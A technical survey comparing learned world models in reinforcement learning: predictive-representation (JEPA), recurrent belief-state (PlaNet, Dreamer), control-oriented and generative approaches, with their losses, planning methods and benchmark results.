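# Learned world models in reinforcement learning: predictive, control-oriented and generative approaches compared

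## World models in reinforcement learning and the terms needed to compare them

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions. The prediction may be an image, a vector in a learned space, or just a reward and a value. An agent can use the model to test actions before taking them, which matters when real trials are slow or cause damage. Researchers broadly agree on this much, but disagree about whether the model should predict an abstract representation of the future, keep a running belief about what the agent cannot see, predict only the rewards and values that planning needs, or generate the full observations.

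### Basic terms

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot is the *agent* and the flat it cleans is the *environment*. At each time step $t$ the robot receives an *observation* $o_t$, such as a camera frame, and takes an *action* $a_t$, such as a speed for each wheel. It also receives a *reward* $r_t$, a number that the designer picked to express the goal: perhaps +1 for each patch of dirt and −50 for a trip down the stairs. The *return* is the sum of those rewards over time, usually discounted,

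$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

so that dirt picked up now counts for more than dirt picked up in an hour.

A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with a high expected return. A *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from then on. A robot standing beside a filthy rug earns no reward at that moment, but its state has a high value. *Model-free* methods learn policies and value functions directly from experience, while *model-based* methods also learn a world model.

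A *state* contains enough information that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. For the robot vacuum cleaner, this means its position, the dirt on every tile and the cat's location. If each observation reveals the full state, the problem is *fully observable* and the agent doesn't need its history. If the robot has only one forward-facing camera, the problem is *partially observable*, since two rooms with white walls can produce the same frame. The agent can then use the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$, compressed into a *belief state*, a summary of past observations and actions that stands in for the hidden state. Most modern world models assume this harder, partially observable setting, according to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

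Zidan and colleagues require that a world model take actions as input, that its predictions chain together into a *rollout* (a sequence of predicted steps, each built on the one before), and that the result be used to make decisions. Many predictive systems don't meet this definition. A weather forecast, for example, does not depend on what the forecaster does next. Chaining causes much of the difficulty with world models, because an error at step three becomes part of the input at step four.

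### Where the idea came from

Modern work on learned world models began around 1990, in several groups at once. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a program that learns a world model while it acts and alternates between real and hypothetical steps. On a real step, it acts, observes the next state and reward, and updates the model. On a hypothetical step, it picks a state and an action and uses the model to predict the outcome. Both kinds of step use the same learning rule, which moves the value of the old state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the new one, and strengthens or weakens the action accordingly.

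Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. With a hundred hypothetical steps for every real one, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip, because the hypothetical steps spread information about the reward back through most of the maze during the second trip. Without the model, each trip teaches the agent only one more step, counting back from the goal.

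Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, used two recurrent networks, a controller and a model. The model learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including units that signal pain and reinforcement, and the error in predicted pain flowed back through the model to adjust the controller's weights. Schmidhuber noted that an imperfect model gives the controller wrong gradients, and that a controller that keeps repeating the same poor actions stops producing the experience that would correct the model. Thrun, Möller and Linden chained copies of a model network, one for each action in a plan, and read off the predicted reinforcement at every stage, which is closer to how today's planners work.

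*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the idea in deep learning. Its agent had an image compressor, a recurrent network that predicted the next compressed image, and a small linear controller (867 parameters in the car-racing task). For a second task, dodging fireballs in the video game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely in a simulation generated by the predictive network. The trained agent then survived about 1,100 frames on average in the actual game, above the 750 required to solve the task.

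Since then, the term has broadened. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six different things now called world models, including video predictors, interactive neural simulators, latent predictors that don't generate pixels, and synthetic data generators. They say this is partly because people built what the data allowed, and video is plentiful while recordings with reliable action and reward labels are scarce. *World Models* (2026), a review of 322 sources, classifies systems by what they must provide to whoever uses their predictions rather than by architecture.

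### What people use a model for

A model's *declared use* is the purpose for which its makers offer it. Four uses matter most here, and a model that is good at one can be mediocre at another.

**Planning at decision time.** The agent searches for good actions in the model just before it acts. The standard recipe for continuous actions is model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of actions, executes the first few, and plans again. Inside it usually sits the cross-entropy method (CEM). In the version that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, used for their agent PlaNet, it goes like this:

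1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences of length $H$, with mean zero and variance one.
2. Sample many sequences, roll each one out in the model, and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the best $K$ sequences and refit the Gaussian to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, execute the first action of the mean sequence, observe the result, and start over.

When the task is to reach a goal image, the planner replaces the sum of rewards with the distance between the predicted and goal latent states. The search takes considerable compute. DINO-WM is a recent model that plans in the features of a pretrained image encoder. To push a T-shaped block into place, it samples 300 sequences and keeps 30, and it does this 30 times, for a total of 9,000 rollouts per planning round.

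The quality of this search affects the score attributed to the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three published models, changing only how CEM draws its samples and keeping the networks, the cost function and the number of rollouts fixed. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so the point estimate is that at least 55% of the reported failures were due to the search rather than the model (the lower 95% confidence limit is 38%). DINO-WM, for instance, reads actions in blocks of five, but the released planner drew the five independently, so most of the variation cancelled out within each block. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and held it for the whole block.

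*Tree search* is the more natural choice when there are a modest number of discrete actions, as in chess. The algorithm builds a tree from the current state, adding a branch for each action it tries and calling the model for each new node. It uses a learned policy to choose which branches to try first, and a learned value function to estimate the return beyond the leaves so that the search can stop early. It then passes the results back up to the root, where the agent chooses its action.

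**Training a policy on imagined rollouts.** Dyna did this, and so did the Doom agent. The policy acts inside the model and improves its predicted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model},\,\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right],$$

where the hat marks a prediction. The agent pays for the computation during training and then acts with a single pass through the policy network. A planner pays at every decision but can turn to a new goal straight away.

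**Evaluating policies.** Running several versions of a robot policy on a robot to find the best one takes a long time. *RoboWorld* (2026) instead tests each policy in a world model. The policy acts on a generated image, the model generates the next image from that action, and the cycle repeats. This is a *closed-loop test*, in which predictions influence actions and those actions affect later predictions. An *open-loop test* only compares predictions with recorded data. Over eight policies, the scores correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot trials, and the evaluation took about 100 GPU hours.

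A high correlation can hide large errors on individual policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that an earlier video model had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, and the strongest policies are the ones a developer has to choose between. The paper's improved model ranked eight policies in exactly the same order as a conventional simulator, but eight is a small sample. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states. Success on one set of scenes also does not carry over to all others. When *PolaRiS* (2025) tested open-source video models in varied, unfamiliar scenes, one often hallucinated as soon as the robot touched an object.

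**Producing training data.** The model runs offline, and its output is added to the training set of another policy. *DreamGen* (2025) generates videos of robots at work, infers the actions that would have produced them, and mixes the result one to one with real recordings. The usefulness of such data varies. In *DexTouch-WM* (2026), which predicts touch as well as vision, replacing half of 200 real demonstrations with synthetic ones lowered one policy's mean score on a physical robot only slightly, from 0.731 to 0.694. In the same experiments, however, models that behaved alike as evaluators were not equally useful as sources of data.

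### One template for all four families

Nearly every world model in this comparison fits one scheme, and writing it down once makes the differences much easier to see. An *encoder* turns the history into a *latent state*, $z_t = e(h_t)$. A *transition* predicts the next one from the action, $\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$, either as a single vector or as a distribution. *Output heads* then read quantities off the latent state: an observation $\hat o$, a reward $\hat r$, a value $\hat v$, a policy $\hat p$. The training loss is a weighted sum:

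$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[ \beta_o\, \ell_o(\hat o_t, o_t) + \beta_z\, \ell_z(\hat z_{t+1}, \bar z_{t+1}) + \beta_r\, \ell_r(\hat r_t, r_t) + \beta_v\, \ell_v(\hat v_t, v_t^{\text{targ}}) + \beta_p\, \ell_p(\hat p_t, \pi_t) \Big] + \beta_\Omega\, \Omega$$

Each $\ell$ measures an error and each $\beta$ is a weight that the designer sets; a weight of zero switches the term off.

- The observation term asks for pixels or sensor readings. When the model has to reproduce an observation from its own latent state, this is *reconstruction*.
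- The latent term compares the predicted latent state with $\bar z_{t+1}$, the one that an encoder computes from the next observation once it arrives.
- The value target $v_t^{\text{targ}}$ typically combines a few steps of recorded reward with a later value estimate.
- The policy target $\pi_t$ is usually an improved policy that a tree search has found.
- The regulariser $\Omega$ constrains the latent states. Without some such device the latent term has a trivial solution, *collapse*, in which the encoder maps every input to the same vector and prediction becomes trivially perfect.

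The families then differ in which terms they switch on.

| Family | Main terms in the model's loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive representations | latent, regulariser | joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) |
| Recurrent belief state | observation, latent, reward | PlaNet, Dreamer |
| Control-oriented | reward and value, plus policy in MuZero and latent in TD-MPC2 | MuZero, TD-MPC2 |
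| Generative | observation | diffusion and video models |

The table simplifies a few points. In PlaNet, the latent term is a divergence between the belief distributions before and after the new image arrives, so it both trains the transition and regularises the encoder. PlaNet also has an image decoder that is not used in planning; Hafner and colleagues kept it because images give a rich training signal. Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, does learn a policy and a value function, but on imagined rollouts and with separate losses.

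The families are also not mutually exclusive. "Recurrent belief state" describes how a model remembers, while the other three rows describe what it predicts, and a designer can choose the two separately. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) keeps Dreamer's reconstruction and reward terms but builds the model around transformers. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes UniZero's loss as combining a latent term like a JEPA's with the reward, value and policy terms of MuZero, with policy targets taken from tree search. Such hybrids are common enough that asking which term helped is often more useful than asking which family is best.

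### Objective mismatch and model exploitation

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term *objective mismatch* for the gap between the loss a model trains on and the quality of the decisions made with it. Training optimizes accuracy across the whole dataset, but control depends on accuracy along the few paths that matter, so a model with a better training loss can lead to worse decisions. By adjusting only the last layer of one model, Lambert and colleagues cut its reward on a pole-balancing task from 176 to 98 while slightly improving its predictive likelihood.

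*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner or policy scores well in the model by finding actions whose results the model overestimates. A low average error does not prevent this. *Mismatched No More* (2021) points out that optimisation can steer an agent into the few states where an accurate model is wrong. For example, when Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the randomness of their Doom model almost to zero, its monsters stopped firing. The controller trained in that model survived 2,086 frames there but only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for a random policy.

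## The case for predicting representations (JEPA)

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's camera faces a window, and the wind is moving a tree outside. A model that predicts the next frame will get the leaves wrong however long it trains. The leaves fill many pixels, so they account for much of the training loss, even though they are irrelevant to cleaning. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, built a research programme on this point in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argued that much of what a camera will see next is unpredictable or irrelevant, so a world model should predict a representation of the next observation, which lets the encoder discard those details.

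A line of algebra makes the argument more exact. With a squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible next frames, and the loss left over is their variance:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(h_t,a_t)-o_{t+1}\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)\big].$$

The wind sets that floor, and training cannot lower it. If the model predicts the embedding $e(o_{t+1})$ instead of the frame $o_{t+1}$, the floor becomes the variance of the embedding, which depends on the encoder. An encoder that discards the leaves has a lower floor than one that records them, so training pushes the encoder towards discarding them. The position of the sofa is predictable, so keeping it does not raise the floor.

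*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) summarises LeCun's larger plan as a hierarchy of such models working at several time scales. An agent would use them to plan by MPC, without reconstructing observations or explicitly modelling rewards. Leaving out rewards is a large part of the appeal, because the training data need only contain frames and actions, and the user can choose the goal after training.

### The loss and its trivial solution

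A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) keeps only the latent term of the general template, plus some protection against collapse. Writing the encoder as a function of a single frame for brevity, the prediction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(e(o_t),a_t)-e(o_{t+1})\rVert^2 .$$

Let $e(o)=c$ for every observation and $f(c,a)=c$ for every action. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c-c\rVert^2=0,$$

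and no squared error can be lower. Collapse is LeCun's mechanism taken too far: dropping the leaves lowers the loss, and dropping the sofa as well removes whatever error remained. Every JEPA therefore needs something that stops the encoder from throwing everything away, and researchers have tried four main devices.

**A slowly updated target encoder.** The model keeps a second copy of the encoder, with weights $\bar\theta$ that trail the trained weights $\theta$:

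$$\bar\theta\leftarrow m\bar\theta+(1-m)\theta,\qquad m \text{ just below } 1.$$

The slow copy supplies the target, and no gradient flows through it, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The image model I-JEPA and the video model V-JEPA both work this way. The constant solution still has zero loss, but training tends not to reach it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to say when it will work. The procedure can fail badly in small models. In a maze task from *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), a JEPA with a slow target reached 4% of its goals, against 54% for one with the penalties described next.

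**Variance and covariance penalties.** PLDM, a model from Sobal and colleagues, adds terms that a constant encoder cannot escape. The most important is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max\big(0,\,1-\operatorname{std}(z_d)\big),$$

where the standard deviation of each latent dimension runs over a batch of examples. A constant encoder has a standard deviation of zero and pays the full penalty in every dimension. That leaves a loophole, since all $D$ dimensions could carry the same number, so a covariance term penalises dimensions that vary together. The version that Maes and colleagues trained for comparison has seven terms, including one for smoothness over time and one for recovering the action from two successive latent states. That means six weights to tune. They searched 256 settings on one task, and the best one switched two of the seven terms off.

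DINO-WM freezes the weights of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million images, and trains only the predictor. The encoder cannot collapse because it is frozen. But the planner is limited to what DINOv2 learned to represent, and DINO-WM uses roughly 200 times as many tokens (the vectors that a transformer processes) per frame as LeWorldModel.

**A Gaussian regulariser.** LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, fixes the whole distribution that the latent states should follow: a Gaussian with mean zero, unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Its regulariser, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), works like this:

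1. Draw $M$ random directions $u^{(m)}$ of length one in the latent space.
2. Project the $N$ latent states in the batch onto each direction, which gives $M$ lists of ordinary numbers.
3. For each list, compute the Epps–Pulley statistic, which measures the distance from a standard bell curve by comparing characteristic functions, with a weighting $w(t)$:

$$T^{(m)}=\int w(t)\,\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\,i t\,u^{(m)\top}z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2dt .$$

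4. Average the $M$ statistics and add the result to the loss.

One-dimensional checks are enough because, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose projection onto every direction is a standard Gaussian is itself a standard Gaussian. A constant encoder's outputs project to a single point in every direction, so it receives a large penalty.

LeWorldModel applies this to a model with actions. Its entire loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$, with $M=1024$ directions and $\lambda=0.1$, and gradients flow through every part of the model. The number of directions hardly affects the results, so $\lambda$ is the only loss hyperparameter that needs tuning. Success on the main test task stayed above 80% for $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.2.

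### Planning towards a picture

To set such a model a task, the user supplies an image of the desired outcome. The planner then minimises the distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal's, $z_g=e(o_g)$:

$$a^*_{1:H}=\arg\min_{a_{1:H}}\lVert\hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2 .$$

The planner usually searches for actions with the cross-entropy method (CEM) inside a model-predictive control (MPC) loop. A new task requires only a new goal image, so nobody has to write a reward function.

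The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2-AC. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels, then froze it and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data, with ten trials per task in each. The arms reached a target position in every reaching trial. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. With images of intermediate steps as subgoals, they picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, which is still slow for a robot but much faster than the roughly 4 minutes it took with Cosmos, a model that generates video.

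LeWorldModel is at the other end of the scale. It has 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and compresses each frame into 192 numbers. It trains on one GPU in a few hours. It completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. On Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, Maes and colleagues measured the following success rates over 50 test trajectories and three training runs:

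| Model | Protection against collapse | Loss weights to tune | Push-T success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | variance and covariance penalties | 6 | 78% |
| DINO-WM | frozen encoder | 0 | 92% |
| LeWorldModel | SIGReg | 1 | 96% |

The gap between the top two is small for a test of this size. LeWorldModel also came first on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in 3D, and both rivals beat LeWorldModel on the easiest task, moving a dot from one room to another. Maes and colleagues suspect that a 192-dimensional Gaussian is a poor match for a task with only two degrees of freedom. Their measurements don't quite support this, since the dot's position was as easy to read from LeWorldModel's latent states as from PLDM's. That suggests the problem is in the predictor or the planner instead.

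One of their experiments tests LeCun's claim about what an encoder drops. They altered recorded scenes midway, either by teleporting objects or by changing an object's colour, and tracked the prediction error. Teleporting raised the error significantly in all three environments, while the colour changes had a weaker effect that was not significant. The model therefore responded more to physical changes than to changes in colour, but it had also lost information that a robot might need. A small network trained to predict the gripper's rotation from the latent state reached a correlation of only 0.21, against 0.92 with DINO-WM's features.

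### When the latent state matches the true state

Planning by minimising latent distance would be justified if the latent space faithfully copied the world's real variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) works out when this happens. Suppose the world has a true state $s$ of $N$ numbers, such as joint angles, and an unknown function $g$ renders it as an image. The encoder $e$ sees only $g(s)$, so at best it can recover the true state up to a choice of axes, $e(g(s))=Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

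They prove that LeJEPA achieves this when the true variables are independent and Gaussian and drift from one moment to the next as

$$s'=\rho s+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\quad 0<\rho<1.$$

The proof is short enough to sketch. Let $u=e(g(s))$ be the latent state, which SIGReg has made a standard Gaussian. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert u'-u\rVert^2=2N-2\sum_i\mathbb{E}[u'_iu_i],$$

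so lowering the loss means raising the correlation between successive values of each component. Now split $u_i$, as a function of $s$, into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, with shares $w_1,w_2,w_3,\dots$ of its variance that sum to one. A part of degree $d$ keeps a correlation of $\rho^d$ from one moment to the next. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[u'_iu_i]=w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\le\rho,$$

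with equality only if $u_i$ is purely linear. Any bend in the representation makes it harder to predict. And since rotations preserve distances, planning in this latent space gives the same actions as planning with the true state, provided that the cost is also unaffected by rotation.

Conversely, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the guarantee holds. When Klindt and colleagues trained an encoder on images of the Reacher arm in Gaussian-sampled poses, a linear readout explained up to 95% of the variance in the joint angles. With images from the episodes of a trained agent, the overall fit never rose above 50%, because an agent pursuing a goal visits a narrow and lopsided set of poses. Most robot data comes from such agents, but Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something closer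 to a random walk. Still, LeWorldModel learned from those same Reacher episodes and beat its rivals there, so planning well over short distances evidently does not require linear recovery. The theorem also does not cover actions, whose effects the predictor still has to learn.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, connect the training loss to the quality of plans. They define regret as the probability of reaching the goal that the agent loses by following its plan instead of the best one. For a plan of $T$ steps they prove

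$$\text{regret}\le 2\,T\,C\,\sqrt{\max_a R(a)},$$

where $R(a)$ is the training risk for action $a$, under a slightly different anti-collapse term, and $C$ depends on how often the data contain the goals relative to the starting points. They then split the risk in two. A larger latent state loses less information about the dynamics, but takes more data to estimate. Pixel prediction is the extreme case, with nothing lost to compression and the most to estimate. This is LeCun's argument restated as statistics, and it suggests that the right amount to drop depends on how much data there is.

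The bound has limited practical use. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the risk is tiny. The multi-step version also assumes that every action has exactly one outcome, which excludes the swaying tree example that motivated the approach.

### What makes planning work in practice

Neither theory tells an engineer which encoder to use or how long to train on rollouts. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, started from DINO-WM and varied one component at a time. The best settings differed between simulated navigation and real robot data:

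| Component | Simulated navigation | Real manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | small DINOv2 | large DINOv3 |
| Predictor layers | 6 | 12 |
| Rollout steps in training | 2 | 6 |
| Frames of context in training | 3 | 5 |
| Planner | CEM | CEM |

Bigger networks helped on the real data but not on simulated tasks, perhaps because those tasks are too simple to need them, or because a larger latent space is harder to search. DINO-family image encoders beat V-JEPA's video encoders. Terver and colleagues attribute this to DINO's sharper object boundaries, which mean that only a few tokens change when a cup moves, so the predictor can learn the change more easily.

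The row on rollout steps reflects a trade-off. During planning, the predictor takes its own outputs as input, and if each step multiplies an input error by a factor $\Lambda>1$, the error after $H$ steps grows roughly as $\Lambda^H$. Training on multi-step rollouts lowers $\Lambda$ but makes single-step prediction slightly less accurate. The trade-off favored six steps on real recordings and two in simulation.

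Models that also received the robot's joint readings did consistently better. Without them, an arm would come close to the goal and then oscillate, because the last centimetre barely changed the embedding. Planners that follow the gradient of the latent distance did very well on simple reaching tasks, where that distance decreases smoothly towards the goal, but very poorly in mazes, where they got stuck.

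The combined recipe succeeded more often than DINO-WM, both at navigating past a wall (79% versus 64%) and on Push-T (70% versus 66%). Maes and colleagues measured 92% for DINO-WM on Push-T under their own protocol, so comparing rates across papers is unwise. V-JEPA 2-AC scored slightly higher than the recipe on one simulated placing task, 33% to 31%, but the difference was well within the error bars. Terver and colleagues caution that a model can accurately predict the effects of many actions and still fail at planning.

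### Objections and replies

LeCun's argument works well for things that are unpredictable and irrelevant, like leaves, but unpredictable things that matter to the task are harder to handle. If the cat in the doorway may dart left or right, a predictor trained with squared error outputs the average of the two latent states, which may match no possible future. Terver and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that their benchmarks have deterministic dynamics and that frequent replanning corrects some errors.

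Huang's variational JEPA replaces the single vector with a distribution over the next latent state, so a planner can sample several futures. Training raises the probability of the latent states that the target encoder produces, with a divergence penalty as regulariser. Squared error is the special case of a Gaussian with fixed variance. Huang tested the model on a small linear system with a "noisy TV", a high-variance distraction, and it filtered out noise that ruined the representations of models trained by reconstruction. But the noisy TV is a distraction like the leaves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model handles the cat.

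**Latent distance as a measure of progress.** Two points on either side of a wall look almost the same to a camera, and may have nearby latent states, yet the only door may be a long way off. A planner that minimises distance to the goal will press against the wall. Destrade and colleagues reply by training the encoder so that distance means travel time. They define

$$V(s,g)=-\lVert e(s)-e(g)\rVert$$

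and fit it to a goal-conditioned value function, one that charges a cost of 1 for every step spent away from the goal $g$. In one version they replace the ordinary distance with an asymmetric one, since getting from A to B can take longer than getting back. That version reached 71% and 96% of goals on two wall tasks and 63% in the maze. A standard JEPA with variance and covariance penalties reached 55%, 89% and 54%.

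These results only partly support the JEPA programme. The best encoder was trained on the value loss alone, and adding the prediction loss lowered its performance in all three environments, to 43% in the maze. Destrade and colleagues expect prediction to matter more in random environments, where their value estimate is biased, but they did not test any.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, drop the distance and ask how probable the goal is, given the actions. Their model, S-JEPA, is a denoiser $D$: during training it receives a noisy version of a future latent state, along with the past and a candidate action sequence, and recovers the clean one. To score a plan, they add noise to the goal itself and measure how well the denoiser restores it:

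$$E(a)=\sum_\tau\lambda_\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\lVert D(z_g^{\tau};\,h_t,a)-z_g\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $z_g^\tau$ is the goal with noise level $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ is the random noise. If the actions make the goal likely, the denoiser restores it easily. At the highest noise level nothing of the goal is visible, the denoiser can only return the average future, and the score reduces to the ordinary latent distance. The lower levels contain the extra information, including whether the goal is one of several distinct outcomes.

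This is also a more convincing answer to the averaging objection than the noisy TV example. When actions did not fully determine the future, S-JEPA reached the goal in 86% of cases, compared with 38% for latent distance. On a real robot arm given a goal image, it completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60. It also needs no step-by-step rollout, and it matched DINO-WM's planner on a maze task in a sixteenth of the time. However, Hu and colleagues report that for goals beyond its training horizon, the score ranks the correct actions no better than chance.

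Some of the trouble has a simpler cause, which is where the planner applies its cost. An MPC planner often executes only part of the plan it optimises, say three steps of ten. Vesessook and Yang note in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that a cost on the tenth step then evaluates a point in the plan that the controller never reaches before it replans. Scoring the last executed step instead fixed the results of LeWorldModel-style models on Push-T and the two-room task.

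An encoder can satisfy SIGReg and still ignore what the task depends on. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. One bounced around by itself, and the agent had to steer the other to a target without a collision. The latent states did not collapse, but distances between them had a correlation of 0.40 with the position of the free ball and −0.0008 with that of the ball the agent controlled, and planning failed. They fixed this by adding a small network that has to recover the objects' positions from the latent state during training. This requires telling the model which objects matter, which it was originally supposed to learn through prediction alone.

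### Who is pursuing it

JEPA world models are still a small part of the field. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) count 5 among 163 papers that implement a world model, although their selection favoured models that generate observations. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a start-up that builds world models of this kind. He also co-authored PLDM, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and the Terver study, so much of the favourable evidence comes from one group of collaborators at Meta, New York University and Brown. The theory by Cui and colleagues, S-JEPA and the two-ball experiment come from other groups.

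The most obvious gap is planning over long horizons. LeWorldModel looks 25 time steps ahead, and its paper lists short horizons as a main limitation. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) returns to the hierarchy LeCun sketched in 2022 and trains world models at several levels together, end to end.

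## The case for a recurrent belief state (PlaNet and Dreamer)

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's camera takes a picture of a ball in the middle of the floor. The picture doesn't show whether the ball is rolling towards the robot or away from it. It also doesn't show the cat that went behind the sofa a minute ago, or that the robot has already cleaned the bedroom. That information is in the earlier images and actions, so PlaNet and Dreamer keep a belief state and update it with each new observation.

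### Updating a belief

Probability theory prescribes how to do this. Let $s_t$ be the hidden state of the environment. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over that state, given everything so far:

$$b_t(s)=P(s_t=s\mid o_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t).$$

Each time step changes the belief twice. The agent first predicts where things will have moved, using its last action, and then corrects the prediction with the new observation:

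$$\bar b_t(s')=\int P(s'\mid s,a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s)\,ds,\qquad b_t(s')\propto P(o_t\mid s')\,\bar b_t(s').$$

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the cat being behind the sofa and 0.1 to it being in the kitchen, and the cat changes rooms with probability 0.2 per minute. A minute later, the predicted probability that the cat is behind the sofa is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The robot then drives past the sofa and sees nothing. It would miss a cat hidden there half the time and would always see nothing if the cat were in the kitchen, so the correction multiplies 0.74 by 0.5 and 0.26 by 1. After rescaling, the probability that the cat is behind the sofa is 0.59.

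Updating the belief requires only the previous belief, the last action and the new observation, so the agent can discard old frames. The belief retains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. A partially observable problem therefore becomes a fully observable one whose states are beliefs, and standard reinforcement learning methods apply.

The belief state is hard to compute. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in engineering, gives the exact answer when the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Neither condition holds in a flat with a cat in it, and the robot isn't given the probabilities in the formula.

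### The recurrent state-space model

The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) learns an approximation from data. Hafner and colleagues, who introduced it in PlaNet, describe it as a non-linear Kalman filter. Its latent state has two parts, $z_t=(m_t,u_t)$: a memory $m_t$, which a recurrent network updates deterministically, and an uncertain part $u_t$, which the model samples at random. (The Dreamer papers call these $h_t$ and $z_t$.) One step looks like this:

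$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & m_t=f(m_{t-1},u_{t-1},a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat u_t\sim p(u_t\mid m_t)\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & u_t\sim q(u_t\mid m_t,o_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The prior corresponds to the prediction $\bar b_t$, since the model computes it before the observation arrives, and the posterior corresponds to the corrected belief. The agent uses the posterior while it acts. When it plans or imagines, it has no new images to correct the prediction, so the model samples from the prior and feeds the sample back into the memory.

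This differs from exact filtering in two ways. The encoder learns to output the corrected distribution directly instead of applying Bayes' rule. The model also passes on one sample instead of the whole distribution, so each rollout follows a single guess about where the cat went, and the uncertainty is visible only across many rollouts.

Hafner and colleagues tested whether the RSSM needs both its deterministic and random parts by comparing it with a purely deterministic recurrent network and a purely random state-space model on PlaNet's six simulated control tasks. The agent did not learn without the random part. A deterministic model can represent only one future, which also makes its errors easy for a planner to exploit. Performance also suffered without the deterministic part, because information has to pass through a new random draw at every step. In theory the network could preserve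 information by learning to set some of the variances to zero, but training may not find that solution.

In one of those tasks, the agent must swing up a pole on a cart that can leave the camera's view. PlaNet scored 821 after 1,000 episodes, while D4PG, a strong model-free agent, scored 862 after 100,000. The same kind of planner scored 850 with access to the true simulator, so using the learned belief model instead lowered the score only slightly on this task.

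PlaNet represented the uncertain part of its state with a 30-dimensional Gaussian. Later versions of Dreamer instead use a set of categorical variables, each of which picks one of several codes. This better suits the example of the cat in the doorway, because a categorical distribution can put half its probability on "left", half on "right" and none in between.

### The DreamerV3 loss

The training loss comes from a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the recorded observations:

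$$\ln p(o_{0:T}\mid a_{0:T})\ \ge\ \sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln p(o_t\mid z_t)-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(u_t\mid m_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(u_t\mid m_t)\big]\Big].$$

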